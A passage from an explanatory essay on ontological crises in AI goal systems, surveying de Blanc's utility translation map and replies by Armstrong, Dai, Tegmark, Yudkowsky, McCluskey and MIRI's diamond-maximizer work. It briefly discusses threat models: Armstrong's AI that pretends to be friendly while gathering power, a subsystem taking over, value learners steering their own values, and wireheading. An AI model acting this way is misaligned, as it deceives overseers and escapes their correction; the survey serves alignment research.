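This is an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If φ had matched new cell 5 with any other old cell, the old model would have predicted the wrong signal there. The transitions are harder to match. Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and steps right. The map φ translates new cell 2 to old cell 2, and the old model moves the agent to old cell 3. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ then translates old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The new model moves the agent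 to new cell 3, so this prediction adds −log 0.283, or about 1.26, to the sum. A step right from new cell 4 adds nothing, because the prediction and the new model both put the agent in new cell 5.

De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the end cells and roughly true of the old inner cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. It is not true of the new middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, less than its probability of returning as either neighbor. Some loss is unavoidable because the old ontology has no middle cell.

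Two further goals, which are not in de Blanc's paper, show more of what the map does.

| Goal | Utilities of the four old cells | Utilities of the five new cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0 |

The graded goal keeps its order, and the middle cell gets a value halfway between those of its neighbors. But the steps are no longer equal. The agent gains a full point for leaving the left end or reaching the right end, and half a point for each step in between.

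In the old four-cell corridor, the agent's favorite cell was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the map gives full value to the one next to the right end. The programmer may or may not have intended that. The old utility function doesn't show which cell the programmer meant, because its four numbers would have been the same in either case.

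### What the method leaves out

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject rather than close it. His hill-climbing search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change could improve even though better maps existed. An agent that stopped at one of them would translate its goal differently than it would with a better map, and it could not tell this from the search alone.

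The method also needs the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same, so it does not cover an agent that acquires a new camera while revising its physics. De Blanc leaves open what to do about models with different time steps or continuous quantities. The size of the maps is a more basic obstacle. The corridor maps have 20 entries each, but a model of just 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million states, and a map between two such models would have about a trillion entries.

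De Blanc's agent is uncertain both about which model is right and about which state the world is in according to that model. He suspects that this distinction may be unnecessary. A programmer could instead write one very large model, give utilities for some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values in a new ontology.

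De Blanc does not discuss a limit that comes from the form of φ. The probabilities in each column add up to 1, so every new state must correspond to some old state or mixture of old states. Pärnpuu considers a system whose goal is to find someone's sister, and which then learns that the person has no sister. A map like de Blanc's would still assign each new state a utility, based on the old states it most resembled in structure. It cannot represent the fact that the goal rested on a mistake.

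One early reader thought it was premature to look for an algorithm, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. De Blanc treats each model's own matrices as true and the translated ones as approximations, but he does not explain why the divergence is better than other measures.

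### Colthurst's staircase

Thomas Colthurst made a more specific objection in an online post in 2013. He imagined a robot that thinks the world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so that U(x) = x. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map sends positions 0 to 9 to the old position 0, positions 10 to 19 to the old position 1, and so on, so the robot gains nothing by moving from 10 to 19 and then gains a whole point by taking one more step. Colthurst thought that the robot would really want its utility to rise steadily, as in U′(x) = x/10.

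A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so if the probabilities shift gradually from one old state to the next, the averages will rise gradually. This is correct, and the middle cell of the corridor is an example, since its value of 1.5 lies between 1 and 2. But de Blanc's sum does not include utilities, so it does not favor a smooth result. In the graded corridor, an even slope would be (0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3), and the difference can change what the agent does. Suppose it can stay in cell 2 or take a gamble with a 0.4 chance of cell 4 and a 0.6 chance of cell 1. With the values from de Blanc's map, staying is worth 1 and the gamble 0.8, so the agent stays, but on the even slope staying is worth 0.75 and the gamble 0.9, so it gambles.

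Colthurst's alternative was to start with a prior over utility functions, a rule that assigns a plausibility to each possible function before the robot considers its old goal. The robot would then pick the most plausible function that agrees with the old goal on average. In his example, the ten new positions that correspond to the old position 3 must have an average utility of 3. The function x/10 gives averages that are 0.45 too high, but subtracting 0.45 from every value fixes this without affecting any decision. The prior could favor functions that give similar values to states one action apart, functions that respect the symmetries of the new ontology, or functions that a short program can compute.

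He acknowledged that this moves the difficulty into the choice of the prior, which he called the robot's "meta-preferences". Suppose a robot is cautious about a resource X, so that it prefers a sure amount to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers a resource Y, its old goal does not determine whether it should be cautious about Y as well. Colthurst thought there was no right answer in general, and that a designer who ignored such questions would be surprised by the robot's behavior. His proposal seems better than searching for the best structural match, mainly because it makes the designer's choice visible.

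He also had a smaller complaint, that the agent should not need to construct φ at all. Evidence strong enough to change a scientist's ontology usually shows how the old ideas relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light and also gave the rule for combining them. This works well when someone derives a new theory with the old one in mind, but a machine that learned its new model from raw data might have no comparable information about how the two models relate.

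### When translation fails

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought de Blanc's approach sensible and asked what would happen if it failed. His post "AI ontology crises: an informal typology" ranked five outcomes by how dangerous they would be. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists it among the notable posts on the subject.

| Result of the crisis | Danger |
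| --- | --- |
| The AI can no longer make sense of the world | None |
| The goal becomes random, and the AI cannot affect how well it does | Low |
| The goal becomes random, but the AI can still pursue it | Very high |
| The goal resembles the old one, with many errors | Maximal |
| The goal resembles the old one, with a few errors | High |

Armstrong thought an ontological crisis was very unlikely to make an AI lose its grasp of the world, because the AI's own observations and reasoning would have caused the crisis. If the crisis left it with a random goal that it could pursue, the AI would still seek power and pretend to be friendly until it had enough, but its goal might be so bizarre that people would notice. He thought the worst case was a goal that looked much like the old one but contained many errors, because the change would be hard to detect. If there were only a few errors, safety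 precautions in the original goal might partly survive.

An approximate method that stops at a poor local optimum would probably produce a map that preserves much of the old goal and distorts the rest. Such a map falls in the two rows whose failures people would find hardest to notice.

Other participants disputed Armstrong's reassuring suggestion that an AI unable to affect its score would probably become catatonic. One commenter replied that it would more likely gather resources in case it did have some influence. Armstrong answered that he meant an AI for which influence was impossible, not just difficult. Another commenter thought Armstrong was picturing a confused person who falls over. A large AI, the commenter argued, might contain a memory-management subsystem that could keep working, and even take over, once the main goal no longer guided it. The designers would then need to have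 built in a safe shutdown beforehand. This second objection seems stronger because it does not depend on how likely the AI thinks it is to have influence.

### Learning the goal, or describing it

Two other designs from 2011 also avoid defining the goal directly over a fixed list of states. They appear to be independent of de Blanc's work. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) does not cite him, and a newsgroup post by Tyler (2011) shows that a draft of it was public in April, before de Blanc submitted his paper. Hibbard discusses Dewey at some length but does not cite de Blanc either.

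Dewey was mainly concerned with agents that maximize rewards, which he expected to work at cross-purposes to people. His alternative is a value learner, an agent that does not know its utility function at the start. It has a pool of candidate functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It then scores a history h, a record of everything it has done and observed, by averaging over the candidates:

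V(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U(h).

The design resembles external reference semantics, in which an AI also treats its goal as something to find out. Dewey cites a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky but not *Creating Friendly AI*, so it is unclear from his citations whether he took the idea from there.

A value learner would deal with the whales better than de Blanc's agent does. Its pool of candidate functions could include one that counts whales as fish and another that does not, and the villagers' answers would shift the probabilities between them. Since each candidate scores a history of actions and observations, none becomes undefined when the agent changes its model of physics. But the designers have to write the candidates, and a function that takes camera footage as input and rewards the presence of fish has to include a method for telling where the fish are in the footage. The candidate functions and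 the rule for evidence therefore still depend on an ontology, and Dewey's agent needs its designers to get both right.

Learning a goal can also give an agent an incentive to influence which values it ends up with, a problem Armstrong (2015) studies in *Motivated Value Selection*. A value learner in the bay might ask only the villagers who count whales as fish, if that made the goal easier to meet. Armstrong works out when some types of agent would do this, and describes an "indifferent" agent that would not. De Blanc's map avoids this problem because it ignores utilities.

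Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to stop agents from using the delusion box. His agent learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model instead of from its raw observations. The designers must write the goal as a description rather than a list of states, because they do not know in advance what the model will contain. The agent then looks for something in its model that fits the description.

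In his main example, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The agent scores 1 whenever a switch it controls matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. At the start it has no model, so the description does not yet refer to anything. During a training period, its two sensor readings go through a seven-step cycle. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to produce such a cycle, so the agent infers a third variable, and the description then refers to that variable.

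The agent can also overwrite its own sensor readings, but Hibbard shows that it will not. The environment has a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from its usual pattern, so the agent needs unaltered readings to track the variable it cannot see, and its score would fall if it overwrote them. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would not have this reason to keep observing. He offers examples but no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later proved that agents have no incentive to delude themselves if their utility depends only on an inner state that the delusion does not affect, although Hibbard said in private correspondence that his own utility functions were different in spirit.

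Hibbard comes close to de Blanc's problem when he asks what designers need to know about an environment to write an agent's goal. For a game like chess, they know the whole environment and can write the goal in terms of a finished model. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a goal. The physical world lies between these cases, so the designers have to assume that it contains certain things, such as a man called John Smith who can be healthy or ill. If the agent keeps learning, their description of these things may later match a different part of its model. If the description stops matching anything, the agent may fail or keep exploring to find a match.

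In the corridor example, a description can preserve information that a list of utilities loses. "The third cell from the left" and "the cell next to the right end" pick out the same cell when there are four cells, but different cells when there are five. If a programmer had written either phrase, it would have settled which cell the goal referred to in the longer corridor, which de Blanc's map could only approximate. A description can also fail detectably. An agent looking for a sister who does not exist would find no match, whereas φ would have matched her with something.

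Hibbard's paper does not explain how to match descriptions to the learned model. He assumes that the utility function comes with an algorithm for this, and points to existing research on recognizing people and objects. That may be enough to identify John Smith, but it would not help much with the temperature of a room once the model no longer contains atoms, because the algorithm would have to decide which quantum quantity counts as temperature. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)*, which presents the same approach, points out that the utility function must depend on the agent's entire history, since the model does. Each improvement to the model can therefore change what the goal refers to, and Hibbard's agent has no separate check on whether the new referent is the one its designers meant.

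## Whether humans can translate their own values

De Blanc thought that knowing how people reinterpret their values in a new ontology might help build an AI that serves those values. This assumes that people have a procedure for reinterpreting their values and that it works.

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* page gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. People do get through this and rebuild their goals, which makes de Blanc's idea look promising. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued in his 2012 LessWrong essay "Ontological Crisis in Humans" that there may be no human procedure to copy.

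### Keeping the old ontology

Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects, school physics and a little psychology, and its utility function assigns values to states of that model. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function only works on objects with shapes and colors, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

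People have learned the same physics and kept their values. Dai's explanation is that they never switched to a new world model. The model people use in daily life has three basic kinds of thing (the self, other people and "dumb matter"), and they value things in those terms. When physics matters, they use a formula from the newer theory to improve a prediction in the old model, and their values stay the same. Dai finds this rather clever, because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain, or which are oneself.

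Selfishness, for example, is simple in the everyday model, where one object has the label "self" and a selfish person treats it differently from the others. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Pain is similar. The everyday model works as if each person carried a tag recording how much pain they were in, and people's values take that tag as input, but physics contains no such tag.

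Dai doubts that this approach can extend to a future in which people run on unusual hardware, have vast numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. A selfish person with a thousand copies would have to decide whether "self" means one of them or all of them. A commenter added that if everyone's views should count equally, it is unclear how many votes to give someone who has made many copies of themselves.

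Dai also took seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morals, so only a principled translation would satisfy them. But evolution put the human world model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate it. If so, people would be no better off than the robot. Dai did not claim to know this, and he ended by hoping that one general algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other might solve many ethical problems at once.

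He did not think losing one's faith was much of an ontological crisis. A world of gods, people and matter closely resembles a world of people and matter with no gods, and neither looks much like a world of particles.

### Replies to Dai

One commenter thought Dai had underrated the effect of losing faith. A believer might care about God's displeasure above all, and about other things only to break ties. If that person lost faith, those other things would be all that mattered to them. Dai doubted that anyone has such values, since religious people often disobey what they take to be God's commands. He added that even someone with those values would carry on as before, because a careful reasoner never lowers the probability that God exists to exactly zero.

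Another commenter argued that adapting should be harder when something people value turns out not to exist than when it turns out to have parts. Anything real can be described in terms of basic physics, so a person could in principle rewrite their values using that description. God has no such description if God does not exist, yet people cope with losing their belief in God. Dai asked whether anyone had ever completed such a rewrite, even for an apple. It would have to specify whether a marble or virtual apple counts. People can usually ignore such questions, but not when the word is "pain" and their values depend on what it means.

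A third participant denied that values become undefined at all. The world produces a person's mental picture, and the picture produces a judgment. Let m(w) be the picture that a world w produces, and let U score pictures. Then

V(w) = U(m(w))

is a judgment about the world itself, whatever the person believes the world consists of. It has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), with the person's own perception as the translation map. On this view, people who learn physics find out how their judgments work. They may then dislike what they find and want to change it, but their values do not break down at any point.

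Dai replied that m would have to accept any possible state of the world, and he could not see what process did that. A person's brain supplies m only for worlds that contain the brain. V also gives a high score to any world that produces a pleasing picture, even a false one. A world in which a father wrongly believes that his daughter is happy would score as high as one in which he is right. To exclude such cases, someone has to decide which of the brain's judgments are mistakes, and the commenter agreed that the hard part is deciding what to change. The argument gives a good reason to expect that people will keep making judgments after a change of ontology, but not to think that they know how to translate their values.

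Several readers saw no crisis. One remarked that learning about atoms had not made it difficult to eat apples. Another asked for a present-day example, and Dai named the pain of fetuses and animals. The reader answered that a fetus's pain gradually becomes more important before birth, and that hardly anyone needs to know exactly how important it is. This is fair for most personal decisions, but an AI that weighs probabilities would need an exact figure.

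Another commenter suggested, while calling it armchair speculation, that values and ontology develop together in childhood and then harden. On this account, adults who encounter a new picture of the world add exceptions to their old one, while their children grow up with the new picture and form values to suit it. If this is right, societies get through ontological crises largely because new generations replace old ones. That would not be much use as a model for an AI, since nothing ensures that the children's values resemble their parents'.

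### Souls in heaven

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark questioned the common assumption that an AI will keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent. He imagined an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thought an AI might similarly find that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life was undefined.

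Goals about physical quantities, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe, would stay well defined however much the AI learned. But Tegmark saw no reason to think that maximizing any of them would protect humanity. The goals people want involve words like "good" and "happy", which he traced to human evolution, so an AI might be unable to define them rigorously. A complete measure of goodness would also have to cover more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of possible arrangements of particles. Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has experience judging them.

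Yudkowsky replied to a draft by email on September 3, 2014, and Tegmark posted the reply online. Yudkowsky defined an ontological crisis as a situation in which an AI's utility function either does not run on the model that best fits the AI's evidence or finds nothing of value in it. Dai's robot is an example of the first case. Tegmark's AI may be an example of the second, with a utility function that runs, searches the model for souls, and finds none.

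Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might keep acting, basing most of its choices on unlikely scenarios in which hidden souls exist. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist, in which case one policy would send 3 billion of them to heaven and another would send 1 billion. The expected utilities are 3,000 and 1,000, so the AI prefers the first policy, just as it would if it were certain that souls existed. An AI that has almost stopped believing in souls could therefore keep filling churches. It could also do something much stranger, because the only remaining theories of souls would be those in which science cannot detect them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the utility function has not changed in this story, and the problem arises because the AI still pursues its original goal.

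Tegmark had also argued that people subvert the goal their genes gave them, for instance by using contraceptives, and that an AI might treat its programmers' goal in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that human brains represented goals like sex, which people still want, but never represented passing on genes as a goal. This seems to answer the comparison with genes well, but it does not help with the souls, because the AI's goal does mention them.

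Yudkowsky did not think the problem would be easy, since he expected an AI to need a way to re-attach what it had learned about values whenever its description of people changed. But he found human experience encouraging, because people kept their intuitive grasp of what it means for someone to be happy after discovering that brains consist of neurons.

Dai replied that de Blanc and Yudkowsky were both underestimating the difficulty. If people could already resolve ontological crises, researchers would only have to work out how they do it. He thought people lack this ability, at least in a form general enough to build into an AI, which leaves a hard philosophical problem. The example of neurons fits both views, because people may have translated happiness into the language of neuroscience, or they may have kept it in their everyday ontology and learned the neuroscience separately. A better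 test is a question that the everyday ontology does not answer, such as whether an exact simulation of a happy brain would be happy. People disagree about that, which supports Dai's doubt that they have a general method.

Another participant thought that ontological crises were more likely to lead to relativism than to nihilism. There are several ways to keep talking about "myself" and "others" in a world of particles, and no one has to adopt a particular one. Strictly speaking, the original utility function was not a utility function, because it ranked actions only after someone had chosen an interpretation. This account fits the example of the whales in the bay and also seems the most accurate for Dai's copied and merged minds, but it doesn't help anyone choose an interpretation.

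### Rescuing a utility function

In 2016 Yudkowsky proposed in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. He presents this as advice about what to value, not a description of what people do.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The thought of moving particles gives nobody a warm feeling, and some members of the species might despair, concluding that heat is an illusion. Yudkowsky replies that warm water still has heat in it, and that people now know what heat consists of. In his view, those who say heat doesn't exist are making a value judgment. They have learned only that heat is not a basic ingredient of physics, and have added the claim that only basic ingredients can be valuable.

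Consistency alone cannot settle how people should translate their values, because a person who has lost all feeling for warmth and one who values the motion of particles as heat are both consistent. Yudkowsky asks people who are still confused which of the two they would rather become. One way to decide is to imagine having grown up knowing the facts, without anyone suggesting that they were a reason to panic.

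The rule works well for everyday happiness. If a friend's happiness consists of activity in neurons, that activity inherits its value, and the happiness matters as much as before. The rule helps less with a simulated brain, because someone must still decide whether happiness is the chemistry of the neurons, the pattern of their signals or something else, and only some of these answers would include the simulation. Arbital acknowledges a similar difficulty for a species that has always counted the "heat" of chili peppers as a kind of warmth. If its members learned that peppers and fireplaces are hot in different ways, they might keep valuing both or change their minds about the peppers.

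Souls are harder, because they do not turn out to consist of anything. Yudkowsky's closest example is a person who believes that goodness is whatever God wants, then concludes that there is no God. This person could despair, or look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that. Yudkowsky would rather the person go back to the feelings they had before adopting the theory and connect those to the new picture of the world. He compares this to people who came to value caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. When they learn that caloric does not exist, they should go back to valuing warmth, rather than start valuing electricity because it is the nearest thing to a fluid.

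Tegmark's programmers could do something similar. They might decide that they had wanted souls to reach heaven because they wanted the dead to be safe and happy. But the AI has only a goal about the number of souls, with no earlier feeling to go back to. It could do the same only if it cared why its programmers chose the goal, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 with causal validity semantics.

It is also unclear how far back in a moral view's history to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. A procedure that discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief in equal rights, while one that kept as many moral theories as possible might keep some terrible ones. He suggests that one person could look at the results of both procedures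 and choose between them, but objects that an ancient Greek in that role might have recoiled from a future in which people cared little for a glorious death in battle.

### A case with no obvious answer

In *Ontological Crises* (2018), the blogger Peter McCluskey points out that most examples of ontological crises have a fairly obvious resolution, and he constructs one that does not. A programmer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics builds a powerful AI that cares only about people who exist at the present time. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from the programmer, who then dies. Later, when people have begun to settle other galaxies, the AI uses relativity to think about them.

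In Newton's physics, "now" is the same moment everywhere. In relativity, it depends on the observer's motion, and the difference between observers grows with distance. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, a difference in speed of 30 kilometers per second along the line of sight shifts "now" by about 250 years. Two copies of the AI that agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether a distant person exists yet. The Earth's rotation alone could change which distant people count morally.

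McCluskey considers six ways in which the AI might resolve this.

| Resolution | Whose interests count | His reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the AI's own motion to define "now" | People born by then | Copies of the AI may disagree |
| Choose a standard motion to define "now" | People born by then | The choice looks arbitrary |
| Ask who could have been observed | People born in the AI's past light cone, the region from which light could have reached it | This is probably not why people hold the programmer's view |
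| Ask whose birth the AI can still affect | People born outside its future light cone, the region it can still influence | Possibly astronomical numbers of descendants of distant people would count |
| Conclude that the programmer's view is objectively wrong | Everyone, whenever they are born | People lose control of the AI's ethics |
| Guess what the programmer would have chosen instead | Depends on the guess | People lose control of the AI's ethics |

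Using the AI's own motion stays closest to the rule the programmer wrote. McCluskey would prefer the last resolution if the programmer would have abandoned the rule after learning about relativity. To keep the case hard, he assumes that the programmer would reasonably have thought another option served some of his goals better. All six resolutions seem somewhat counterintuitive to McCluskey, but he does not claim that any of them is wrong.

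The advice to rescue the utility function does not settle this case, because no single thing in relativity corresponds to "the present." McCluskey adds that calling people real or unreal according to a time coordinate feels mind-boggling in relativity, but seems reasonable again as soon as he switches back to a Newtonian model. This is much like the habit Dai described of keeping the old ontology for questions of value.

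### What would count as a solution

One of Dai's commenters doubted that people could agree on what counts as getting through an ontological crisis successfully. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to fit, and some conclude that free will never made sense. Each group thinks its own response is the successful one. The commenter thought that one side had generally won past disputes of this sort for social reasons.

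Yudkowsky judges a rescue of human values by whether ordinary judgments survive it. After a good rescue, a warm summer is still better than a cold winter, and the new view would seem obvious to anyone who had grown up with the facts. By this standard, people have already dealt with the discovery of neurons. Tegmark agreed that de Blanc's corridor has a clear best answer, but he doubted that any behavior would count as a solution if the goal had been confused from the start. For the participant who expected several translations, a crisis could presumably end only when someone chose one, and nobody could show that the choice was correct.

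Dai asked for more than Yudkowsky did. When a reader reported getting through a crisis by giving up realism for instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions, Dai asked whether the domain of the reader's utility function had changed and, if so, from what to what, and how the reader had obtained the new function. He would probably accept a general method that answered such questions without arbitrary choices and also worked for copied and merged minds. Nobody in these exchanges had such a method. Yudkowsky's test may be enough for a person whose life stays much the same, but a powerful AI could create kinds of minds that people have no ordinary judgments about to preserve.

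## Ontology identification and the diamond-making agent

De Blanc's agent starts with a goal that works, but the goal breaks when the agent's model of physics changes. From 2014, researchers at MIRI studied an earlier stage of this problem, which they called ontology identification. Programmers have to write a goal before they know what models their AI will build, so the goal must still aim at the right things in a model nobody has seen. A summary on LessWrong describes the problem as getting an agent to optimize "the same external facts" even as it changes its representation of the world.

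Ontology identification needs a different tool from de Blanc's translation map, which comes from comparing two finished models. Programmers need to write a procedure that will pick the right objects out of a model they cannot inspect in advance.

### How to score an agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, arrived at the problem by asking how to measure an AI's performance. An existing measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, adds up the rewards that an agent A would collect in every computable environment M:

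LH(A) = Σ 2^(−|M|) · R(A, M).

Here R(A, M) is the total reward, and |M| is the length in bits of the program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. This measure favors agents that wirehead, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score what happens in the environment instead.

To score an agent by the amount of diamond, someone has to replace R(A, M) with a count of the diamonds in M. But M is only a program, together with a record of the agent's actions and observations, and no part of it is labeled "atom". Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the goal's ontology in such a model, and which kinds of model make this possible.

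In this framing, the problem arises even if the agent never changes its mind about physics, because a person who wants to grade its work still has to find diamonds inside an unfamiliar program. Soares expected any detailed model of the real world to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But he thought the correspondence might be convoluted and full of edge cases. He regarded de Blanc's paper as a preliminary look at a question that was still open.

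The problem comes up again in the agenda's discussion of teaching an AI what to value from labeled examples. Programmers could label states in the AI's world model "good" or "bad", but the labels might stop applying when the model changed. If they labeled observations such as photographs instead, the AI would first have to work out which objects in its model the labels referred to. Soares and Fallenstein thought this would probably require better methods for building world models with several levels of description.

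They also wanted the AI to notice when its examples were ambiguous. An AI that learned from pictures of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and fill the world with simple animatronic figures. They refer readers to Soares's paper "The Value Learning Problem" for further discussion.

### Why diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) presented the diamond example as a challenge to write a program that, on an unphysically large computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could.

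Yudkowsky chose diamond because people can say exactly what it is, unlike "human flourishing", which may be hard to specify only because human values are complex. The problem also sets aside limits on computing power. It is still unsolved, and he concludes from this that complex values are only part of what makes alignment hard.

In his definition, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. Programmers can settle that question in advance only if they know about neutrons. The agent earns utility for the time each atom spends bonded in this way, as measured by a clock traveling with the atom. Observers in relative motion agree about that quantity, so the goal avoids the trouble with "now" in McCluskey's example.

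The page originally described diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to three others, and the number was corrected to four after a reader, Malcolm Ocean, questioned it. Carbon atoms bonded to three others form graphite, so an agent built to the original wording would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

A real diamond maximizer would also have to understand itself as part of the world and deal with other agents that could predict its behavior. Yudkowsky set these difficulties aside in an "unreflective" version, which runs on a computer separate from the rest of the universe and meets no agents like itself. He thought ontology identification was plausibly the main difficulty left. Christiano commented that the example was good to have at hand, but he doubted that it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

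### An agent that believes in atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons why programmers cannot simply write a function that counts diamonds. They may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks. Even with a complete theory of physics, they may not know how the AI's model represents a diamond.

AIXI shows how bad the problem of representation can be. Its hypotheses are programs that turn its actions into predicted observations. Programmers can interpret a prediction about the webcam because they know the format, but they have no way to interpret what happens inside the program. In Arbital's extreme example, the best predictor simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then uses that civilization's guess about what the webcam will show next. A utility function would have to find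 the civilization and decode its thoughts, which would help only if the civilization had a concept of diamond and had already counted the diamonds.

Arbital therefore imagines an agent with simpler hypotheses, called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. It works as follows.

1. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, and all of them use the same format.
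2. In that format, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to.
3. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.
4. The agent updates the probabilities of these universes as observations arrive, and takes the action with the most expected diamond.

The simulations in the LessWrong tutorial can contain up to 10^100 particles. Since the function works on every universe the agent can consider, the programmers seem to have solved the problem.

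Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. People would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it.

AIXI-atomic has no such step, and it cannot consider a universe with nuclei in it. It will probably explain its observations by assuming that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics. The agent that never abandons its ontology, in the objection to de Blanc's paper, does the same. AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Nobody can say what it would do in practice, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

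Letting the agent consider other kinds of physics does not help if the utility function returns 0 for any universe without type-6 objects. Like the AI that counts souls in Yudkowsky's letter to Tegmark, the agent would base its choices on the unlikely universes that contain what it values. It would therefore take the same actions as an agent that cannot believe in quantum universes.

### Finding diamond in an unfamiliar model

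Rewriting the definition in terms of quantum physics might not be a lasting repair. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so another revision may be coming. The AI is also likely to change its representations for ordinary reasons, such as saving computing power, long before it discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms only when doing chemistry, so its model would contain no complete list of atoms for a function to count.

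Programmers could instead try to locate the AI's existing concept of diamond. They might show it graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond, and record which parts of its model become active. This works until the AI reorganizes its model, and then they have to search again.

Another approach is to teach the AI with labeled photographs. To avoid wireheading, its goal has to be about whatever causes the photographs, not about seeing them. But a photograph of a diamond has many causes, including the light bouncing off the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of labels might narrow this down. For example, pictures of one stone under different lamps would help to rule out the light. Arbital leaves open which labels would single out diamonds from every other sparkly white thing, given that a powerful agent will look for the easiest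 thing that qualifies.

Christiano noticed a stranger difficulty, which is that an advanced AI might conclude distant superintelligences are simulating many AIs just like it. Those superintelligences would then control what it considers the most probable cause of its photographs.

The programmers can talk about causes only if the AI's hypotheses are causal models. One option discussed on Arbital is dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how the variables at one moment affect the variables at the next. These networks can imitate any program with limited memory, so the best predictor might be one that imitates a program simulating the world. The programmers would then again have to look for diamonds inside an opaque program.

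Another idea is to search the model for parts with the right structure. Carbon would be anything that consists of six things of one kind, six of another and six of a third (its electrons, protons and neutrons), and diamond would be carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. This is close to Hibbard's use of descriptions. The search does not depend on where the model stores diamonds, so it can run again after every revision of the model.

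This seems the best of the proposals, but the programmers must still understand the AI's representations well enough to guess what carbon would look like in them. The search would find nothing in a model that represented diamond as a hard, clear material and never divided it into atoms. It would also miss carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

An AI with a multi-level map might avoid some of this problem. Its concept of "sparkly hard stuff" would be at an upper level, linked to the atoms below. When its model of physics changed, the links would change, but the goal would stay attached to the upper level. Dai thought people do something similar when they keep valuing everyday objects after learning physics. But nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even with unlimited computing power.

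When a method gives several answers, Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers rather than average the answers. To do this, the AI must be able to identify its programmers. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, it may not find them in a universe of quantum fields, and a mistake in ontology identification would then disable the safeguard meant to catch it. Builders might avoid the problem in practice if the AI ran on fixed algorithms, or if they could read each change to its model as it happened.

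One commenter on the Arbital page thought the diamond example was creating the difficulty, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, an approach everyone agrees is hopeless for human values. An AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning to recognize programmers under a new theory of physics, and its beliefs would probably adjust without any special mechanism. The commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection, and that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification that nobody had published.

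The objection is convincing for programmers, because an AI could keep recognizing them by what they do, but it is less convincing for diamonds. Ordinary learning only has to classify the things that turn up, while an agent that maximizes diamond will search for unusual things that pass its test for diamond.

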